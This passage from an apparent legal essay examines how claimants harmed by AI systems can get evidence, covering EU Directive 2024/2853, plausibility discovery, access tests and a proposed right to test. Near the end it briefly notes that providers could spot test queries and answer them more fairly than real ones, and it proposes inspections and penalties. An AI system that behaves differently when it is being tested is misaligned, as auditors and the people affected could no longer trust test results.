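The objection most specific to AI is that testing enough sound systems will eventually produce an odd result in one of them. Suppose 1,000 people each test a different sound system for a gap between two groups, using the usual 5% significance level. About 50 will find a "significant" gap by chance. If only those 50 sue, judges will see 50 complaints, each describing a properly run test. The Bonferroni correction won't help, because each person made only one comparison. AI agents that can design and run tests for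 little money will make this more common.

Repeating the test with new queries would remove most of these false alarms. A sound system has a 2.5% chance of again showing a significant gap in the same direction, so only one or two of the 50 would remain. But repeating the test would also turn away some claimants with a real case. If a test has an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, only 64% of the faulty systems would fail it twice. Larger samples would reduce that loss but cost the claimant more.

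The case for a firm threshold is strongest when outputs show the fault and the claimant can easily test for it. Requiring facts in the complaint encourages people to test before they sue, and a repeated test separates good claims from bad ones fairly well. After *Berk v. Choy*, a federal judge could hardly require an expert's report with the complaint, but the complaint can describe the test results. When the outputs don't show the fault, requiring such facts excludes good and bad claims alike. The cost of discovery is still a problem in those cases, but it isn't evidence that a claim is false.

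In *Beyond Probability; Plausibility as Coherence in Asymmetric Litigation*, Cavallini objects that early dismissal puts the risk of error on the party without the evidence. He argues that a complaint should survive if its facts form a consistent account that would establish liability, and that an innocent explanation should defeat the complaint only if it exposes a contradiction in that account. If the defendant holds the facts that would decide between the explanations, he thinks the judge should order limited discovery before ruling.

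According to Cavallini, federal appeals courts disagree about when an innocent explanation defeats a claim. He writes that the Second, Eighth and D.C. Circuits require the explanation to be very compelling, while the Fourth and Ninth require the plaintiff to rule it out. The Ninth Circuit includes California, where many AI companies have their headquarters, so the stricter approach could affect many AI claims. It does not always stop them, since Mobley's case against Workday survived in that circuit.

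Cavallini's test would prevent many wrongful dismissals but would filter out few unfounded claims. "The software rejected me because of my race" is a consistent account, and a chatbot can write a longer one in seconds. The test therefore depends on the limited discovery being cheap, since many unfounded claims would reach it.

### Measuring wrongful dismissals

A direct study would follow dismissed claims until the facts came out some other way.

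1. Collect every complaint about an AI fault filed in certain courts over several years. Searching complaints instead of opinions, with terms such as "algorithm" and "automated", would catch cases that ended without a written ruling.
2. Separate dismissals for lack of facts from those based on standing, arbitration or immunity.
3. Look for later evidence about the same system and version, from regulators, leaks, lawsuits by other people or outside tests.
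4. Give that evidence to lawyers and technical experts who don't know how the judge ruled, and ask whether it would have proved the claim.
5. Do the same for claims that survived, to calculate what share of all well-founded claims the judges dismissed.

The weakness is in the third step, because evidence does not come out at random. Suppose judges dismissed 400 claims for lack of facts, and evidence later emerged about 40 of them and proved 24. That 60% rate may not hold for the other 360 claims, because whistleblowers and regulators presumably pay most attention to systems that do harm. The share of wrongful dismissals could be anywhere from 6%, if none of those 360 was well founded, to 96%, if all of them were.

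Opening the files in a random sample of dismissed cases would solve this. If experts examined 100 dismissed claims and found 30 well founded, the 95% confidence interval for the well-founded share of all dismissed claims would be 21% to 39%. A court or legislature would probably have to order the disclosure, with strict confidentiality. Researchers wouldn't need anyone's permission to test for faults that show in a system's outputs, provided the same version was still running.

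Another study design needs no new disclosure, because many federal courts assign cases to judges at random and some judges dismiss more readily than others. Suppose two groups of judges each receive 1,000 similar cases. The strict group dismisses 500 and the lenient group 300, so the lenient judges let 200 more claims into discovery. If claimants prove 30 more claims before the lenient judges, about 15% of the strict group's 200 extra dismissals were wrongful. This estimate doesn't cover claims that both groups would dismiss. Settlements would also hide the merits of many cases, and a judge who is lenient at the start may be lenient later too. There are currently too few AI lawsuits for this design, so researchers would have to include other cases in which the defendant holds the evidence.

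Nobody seems to have documented a civil claim about an AI fault that was dismissed and then proved right by later disclosures. The closest example is an error in the DNA program FST, which was discovered because a federal court in New York ordered disclosure of the source code in a criminal case in 2016. According to Cen and colleagues, the error led the program to overstate the likelihood of guilt. Without the code, a defendant could not have proved a sound objection to the program.

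Mobley's lawsuit may eventually provide a civil example. Judge Lin dismissed his first complaint for lack of facts and accepted a fuller one six months later. If Mobley proves at trial that Workday's tools discriminated against him, Lin will have initially dismissed a well-founded claim, although he had the chance to correct the complaint.

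## Rules that give claimants evidence earlier

A new European Union law lets people injured by defective products, including AI systems, ask a court for the provider's evidence early in a lawsuit. The United States has no equivalent, but legal scholars have proposed several ways to get evidence to claimants sooner.

### What the European directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. The 27 member states must write it into their national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products that reach the European market after 8 December 2026, so the old rules still govern injuries from earlier products. Under the directive's preamble, however, software counts as newly supplied once an update, or an AI system's continued learning, has substantially modified it. A chatbot released in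 2025 could therefore come under the new rules after such a change.

Many countries were slow to prepare for the deadline. In June 2026, only about a third had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The delay matters because a claimant generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company.

"Product" now includes software, whether it runs on the user's device or the provider's servers. The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but need not prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Some of the details matter a good deal for AI:

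- A warning does not make an unsafe product safe, so a provider cannot escape liability just by telling users that its system makes mistakes.
- A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product's release. A software provider loses this defence if the defect came from an update under its control.
- A court may find a product defective without examining it if it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. Copies of one software version are usually identical, so this could help a claimant whose own copy no longer exists.
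- The existence of a safer product does not by itself prove a defect, which limits what a claimant can show by testing competitors. Rimkutė (2025), in *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, argues that courts can still consider a safer design together with other evidence.

### How a claimant gets the evidence

Article 9 sets out the procedure for disclosure.

1. The claimant sues and presents "facts and evidence sufficient to support the plausibility of the claim".
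2. The court decides what disclosure is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. It can limit who sees a document or attends a hearing.
3. The provider hands over the relevant evidence it has. It may have to compile new documents from its records, and the court can require it to present them in a form the claimant can understand.
4. If the provider fails to disclose, the court presumes that the product is defective.

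The provider can also request evidence from the claimant, if it shows that it needs the evidence to defend itself.

No court has yet decided how much evidence makes a claim plausible under Article 9. The best guide is a January 2026 ruling by the European Court of Justice on similar wording in a competition law directive. A Portuguese consumer group wanted documents from the hotel company Meliá after the European Commission found that it had broken competition law. According to Noerr's *ECJ on disclosure of evidence in antitrust damages cases* (2026), the court held that a claim is plausible if it is "reasonably acceptable" that the conditions for liability are met. The claimant doesn't have to show that this is more likely than not. But the evidence must support the infringement, the damage and the causal link, so the Commission's finding was not enough by itself.

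By analogy, a test showing that an AI system is faulty would not be enough for disclosure without some evidence that the fault had injured the claimant. The analogy is imperfect because the competition directive requires only "reasonably available" facts and evidence, and the court relied on that phrase. Article 9 does not contain that phrase, so national courts might expect more of people injured by products.

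Freshfields, a law firm that advises companies, writes in *Product Risks Today* (2025) that it is also unclear how precisely a claimant must describe the documents and whether a missed deadline counts as a failure to disclose. The firm expects some companies to disclose more than they have to because they fear the presumption of a defect. The directive also leaves evidence held by third parties to national law. That could be a serious gap if the logs belong to a hospital that uses the software and the claimant has sued only the developer.

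### When the court presumes a defect

Failure to disclose is one of several grounds for a presumption under Article 10. The provider can rebut all of them.

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The provider failed to disclose evidence under Article 9 | The product is defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product is defective |
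| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | The product is defective |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect, a causal link or both are likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The safety-rule presumption covers products that lack a legally required means of recording their operation, so a provider that leaves out required logging can't benefit from the missing records. The presumption for obvious malfunctions resembles the American malfunction doctrine. Rimkutė gives the example of a cleaning robot that suddenly accelerates and injures its user.

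The last row is probably the most important for AI. The preamble lists machine learning among the technologies that can make proof excessively difficult. A claimant must argue that the difficulty exists but does not have to prove it or explain how the system works.

The directive does not define "likely" as a percentage, but its preamble contrasts the term with the "high degree of probability" that many national courts demand. A 67% probability of causation might be enough for the presumption but fall short of that higher standard. Where courts already ask only whether a fact is more likely than not, the presumption may add little.

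Freshfields warns that these presumptions could reverse the burden of proof in practice, because judges may find it easier to declare a case too difficult than to examine the evidence. The text offers some protection, since the claimant must still show that a defect or causal link is likely.

### One test result in two legal systems

European and American courts both ask whether a claim is plausible, but for different purposes.

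| | United States federal court | New European rules |
|---|---|---|
| What the claimant presents | Factual allegations, which the judge assumes are true | Facts and supporting evidence |
| When plausibility matters | When the defendant moves to dismiss | When the claimant requests disclosure |
| If the claim is plausible | The case continues, usually into discovery | The court orders necessary and proportionate disclosure |
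| If it is not | The judge dismisses the claim, often with permission to amend | The claimant gets no disclosure under Article 9, but the case can continue |

Suppose an app uses AI to recommend insulin doses from photographs of meals. A woman follows its advice and ends up in hospital with dangerously low blood sugar. A university has tested the same version of the app on 1,000 meals and found 40 dangerously high doses. A competing app gave 10 for another 1,000 meals. If the competitor is a fair example of a sound app, the relative risk is 4 and the probability of causation is 75%, with a 95% interval from about 50% to 87%.

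In an American federal court, the woman would describe her injury and the university's results in her complaint. The judge would assume both were true, so the company could not yet object that the test meals were unusually hard to photograph. It could still argue that she had probably entered her weight wrongly. The fourfold difference would probably be enough for the judge to let the claim proceed. She would then get discovery and eventually have to prove that the defect had more likely than not caused the overdose. If the judge found the claim implausible, the case would end unless she could add more facts.

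In a European court, she would submit the university's report, her hospital records and a screenshot of the recommended dose. The company could challenge the test immediately, because the court would be assessing evidence rather than allegations. If the court accepted the claim as plausible, it could order the company to produce the log of her request and its own tests of that version. If the company refused, the court would presume that the app was defective. It might also presume that the defect caused her injury, because low blood sugar is a typical result of an app recommending too much insulin.

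If the company disclosed its records but they were inconclusive, she could use the 75% estimate to argue that a defect and a causal link were likely. If the court refused disclosure, she could proceed with the evidence she already had, although she might well lose at trial.

The European procedure therefore seems better for someone who has a published test, but less clearly so for someone with only a suspicion. That person might find it cheaper to write an American complaint than to gather evidence for a European court, though the American court would probably dismiss the complaint early.

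### Injuries the directive leaves out

The same procedure would not help a rejected job applicant, however good the test. The directive compensates people only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work. It does not cover discrimination, privacy violations or purely financial losses, so claims like Mobley's against Workday or the homeowners' against State Farm would have to rely on other laws. A claim like Megan Garcia's over her son's death could qualify.

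Even then, a chatbot provider might argue that harmful advice is information, which the directive does not count as a product. According to Rimkutė, an earlier European ruling still applies, under which a newspaper is not a defective product merely because it contains incorrect information. A claimant could reply that a chatbot produces its advice by running software, which the preamble recognises can cause damage "through its execution". The answer could decide whether the directive covers some of the most serious chatbot cases.

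The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in February 2025. It would have applied to fault-based claims, and Binkyte and colleagues think it could have covered discrimination by high-risk AI systems such as hiring tools. Victims would have had a conditional right to request evidence, and a company that refused would have faced a presumption against it.

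Rejected applicants may have lost less than it seems. Binkyte and colleagues point out that the proposal focused on evidence of whether companies had met the requirements of the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, and did not extend to source code or audit logs. An applicant might have learned that an employer had skipped a required check, but not whether the software had rejected them because of their sex.

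Such applicants are left mainly with a right to an explanation, under data protection law or Article 86 of the AI Act. To use either, they need to show that an automated decision significantly affected them. Binkyte and colleagues note that applicants may need the explanation to find that out. An explanation also doesn't let them test the system by changing one detail and seeing whether the answer changes.

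### Limited discovery before a ruling on dismissal

*Codifying Plausibility Discovery* (Gelbach, 2026) proposes two additions to the US federal rules. Both would apply when a defendant argues that a complaint is implausible.

Rule 12(j) would require the defendant to list each allegation it considers implausible or conclusory, then admit it, deny it or say that it does not know. The judge would accept as true any allegation the defendant had not answered in this way. Currently, a defendant can have a case dismissed without denying what the claimant says it did.

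Rule 12(k) would let the claimant request limited discovery about the listed allegations, under three conditions:

- The evidence must be relevant and proportionate under the ordinary discovery rules.
- The claimant must be unable to get it, or something equivalent, by other means without undue hardship.
- The evidence must enable the claimant to write a sufficiently detailed complaint.

If these conditions were met, the judge would have to order the discovery or a limited alternative, unless the complaint was already good enough. The claimant could then file an improved complaint. Under these rules, Workday might have had to admit or deny that its software had screened Mobley's applications. Mobley could have asked for the pass rates of older and younger applicants for a few of the jobs. The later dispute over whether Workday or its customers owned those records suggests that even a narrow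 request might be slow.

Gelbach takes Sarah Palin's defamation suit against the *New York Times* as his model. Palin had to show that those responsible for an editorial knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The editorial was unsigned, so Palin could not know who had written it or what they had been thinking. Judge Jed Rakoff ordered the newspaper to produce the author for questioning, heard testimony from the editor James Bennet, and dismissed the case. An appeals court ruled that such a hearing was improper at that stage, but it also held that Palin's proposed new complaint, which relied heavily on Bennet's testimony, was plausible.

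Little more than an hour of testimony was enough to make Palin's claim plausible, but two juries later found against her. Early discovery can therefore let a claimant past the plausibility threshold without showing that the claim is well founded, and both sides then pay for the rest of the case.

Few judges order such discovery now. In *Iqbal*, the Supreme Court wrote that a plaintiff with a deficient complaint is not entitled to discovery, "cabined or otherwise". The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court covering California, has called discovery for this purpose "simply incompatible" with *Iqbal* and *Twombly*. Gelbach found only 14 district court decisions that used the phrase "plausibility discovery", compared with 2,945 that mentioned "class discovery", which concerns whether a case can proceed as a class action. Some judges may allow plausibility discovery under another name, but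 Gelbach concludes that only a change to the rules would make it widely available.

William Hubbard argues that the pleading standard hardly matters in these cases, because a claimant without good evidence would not find it worth suing under any standard. Gelbach replies that a lawyer may reasonably take a case with few known facts if discovery is likely to supply more. The many complaints that judges have dismissed as implausible also show that people do sue without enough facts.

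Cost is a harder objection to answer. Gelbach expects early discovery to save money overall by discouraging pointless motions, but offers no data. Judges would also have to predict whether evidence they had not seen would make the complaint good enough. A request for bias tests would fail if the company had never run any, however biased its software was.

### A test for disputes over access

A claimant who reaches discovery may still have to argue over which files the provider must disclose. Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test for these disputes. A judge could also use it to decide what limited discovery to allow before ruling on dismissal.

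1. **Need.** The judge asks whether the claimant could already prove the claim, and whether the claimant could prove it with the same access as the provider. The request goes further only if the answer to the first question is no and the answer to the second is yes.
2. **Proportionality.** The judge compares the benefit and risk of the requested access with those of a baseline. The baseline is the least access that would let the claimant reproduce the basis of the claim. For a biased hiring tool, this might be permission to query the tool with a sample of applications.
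3. **Alternatives.** The provider can offer a different kind of access if it is equally useful for proving the point and has at least as good a ratio of benefit to risk. It can even accept that the court will assume the worst about the evidence it withholds.

The request passes the second part if

requested benefit / requested risk ≥ baseline benefit / baseline risk

Benefit here means what the claimant would have to spend to get equivalent access another way. Risk means the provider's possible loss multiplied by its probability.

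Suppose, as a made-up example, that a publisher sues over articles that a model copied. Query access would save the publisher $100,000 and expose the provider to an expected loss of $10,000, so the ratio of savings to expected loss is 10. Permission to search the training data would save the publisher $2 million, but would have a 10% chance of leaking a trade secret worth $4 million. The expected loss is $400,000 and the ratio is 5, so the request to search the data fails.

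That could be the wrong result, because the formula measures how expensive the access would be to replace, which is a poor guide to how much it would prove. If the provider says the model produced similar text by coincidence, a search of the training data may be the best way to find out, while more queries might only produce more similar text. The provider also knows far more than the judge about the value of its secrets, and has a reason to exaggerate it. The test's main strength is that a claimant who passes the first part can always fall back on the baseline, so a claim of confidentiality can't block all access.

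The third part applies Cen and colleagues' idea that one kind of access can replace another. For example, a publisher might want to find out whether a model learned from an article by comparing versions of the model released before and after the article was published. If the provider has retired the older versions, it could offer a search of the training data instead.

Substitutes can leave things out. In the New York Times case, the parties are to search OpenAI's training data for web addresses and for sequences of six words from the articles. Cen and colleagues warn that this search can miss paraphrases and copies republished at other addresses. In experiments, Goyal and colleagues likewise found faults that no number of queries would reveal. A judge would therefore need expert advice on whether a substitute could detect the fault in dispute.

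### A right to test one's own decision

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes giving people evidence before they sue. A person who received an adverse automated decision would have 30 days to request access to a test version of the system. They could then submit up to 50 altered copies of their file to the model version that made the decision.

Stewart illustrates this with Maria, a 58-year-old job applicant. A hiring system scores her at 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference, but would not automatically have to reverse its decision. Maria could also use the result in a lawsuit, since it concerns her own application and the version of the model that scored it.

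To support the proposal, Stewart examined 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. In the disputes that had ended, claimants with some access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, and claimants without it succeeded in 1 of 11. Stewart does not claim that access caused the success, and warns that the difference almost certainly reflects which cases people bring and pursue.

In borderline cases, Stewart counted claimants as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, so claimants with better cases were more likely to count as having access. The figures are therefore weak evidence that a right to test would help people who currently lose.

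In practice, the proposal could also produce false alarms when a system's answers vary at random. If each altered file had a 2% chance of passing by luck, someone who submitted 50 would have a 64% chance of seeing at least one pass. Resubmitting the original file and the most striking altered version several times would help rule this out.

A separate test version also makes it easy for the provider to recognise test queries and answer them more fairly than ordinary ones. Stewart suggests unannounced inspections, mandatory logs and penalties for treating test queries differently.

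### Borrowing facts from other lawsuits

Claimants may also find early evidence in other people's lawsuits. In *State v. Pickett*, an error found in one DNA program's code helped the defence get access to another. A civil claimant might similarly copy facts from a regulator's complaint, or from documents that emerged in an earlier suit against the same provider.

Some American courts consider it illegitimate for a complaint to rely on litigation materials from third parties, even if the claimant has no other realistic source (Gadson, 2021, *Stolen Plausibility*). They have based this doctrine on two federal rules. Rule 11 requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before they sign a complaint, and Rule 12(f) lets judges strike improper material.

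The best reason for the doctrine is that it encourages lawyers to investigate for themselves instead of copying accusations that may be false. Gadson answers that neither the text nor the history of the rules supports a ban, and that a ban is unfair to claimants when others in the legal system can rely on third parties' work. Government agencies also bring cases partly for the benefit of the people who were harmed.

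Gadson's argument is particularly strong for AI, since claimants may be unable to find the relevant facts on their own. Many customers may also use the same model, so evidence from one lawsuit can bear directly on another. A judge can guard against careless copying from earlier cases by asking whether the facts concern the same version of the model and a similar use. But claimants can borrow only public facts, and confidentiality orders often keep the most useful documents sealed.

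The new European directive should make it easier for some claimants to rely on earlier cases. Member states must publish final judgments by their appeal courts and highest courts in cases under the directive, and the European Commission must collect them in a public database. A later claimant could cite such a judgment as evidence that an AI system was defective, or even to invoke the rule on products from the same series. The database will not include the many cases that settle before such a judgment.
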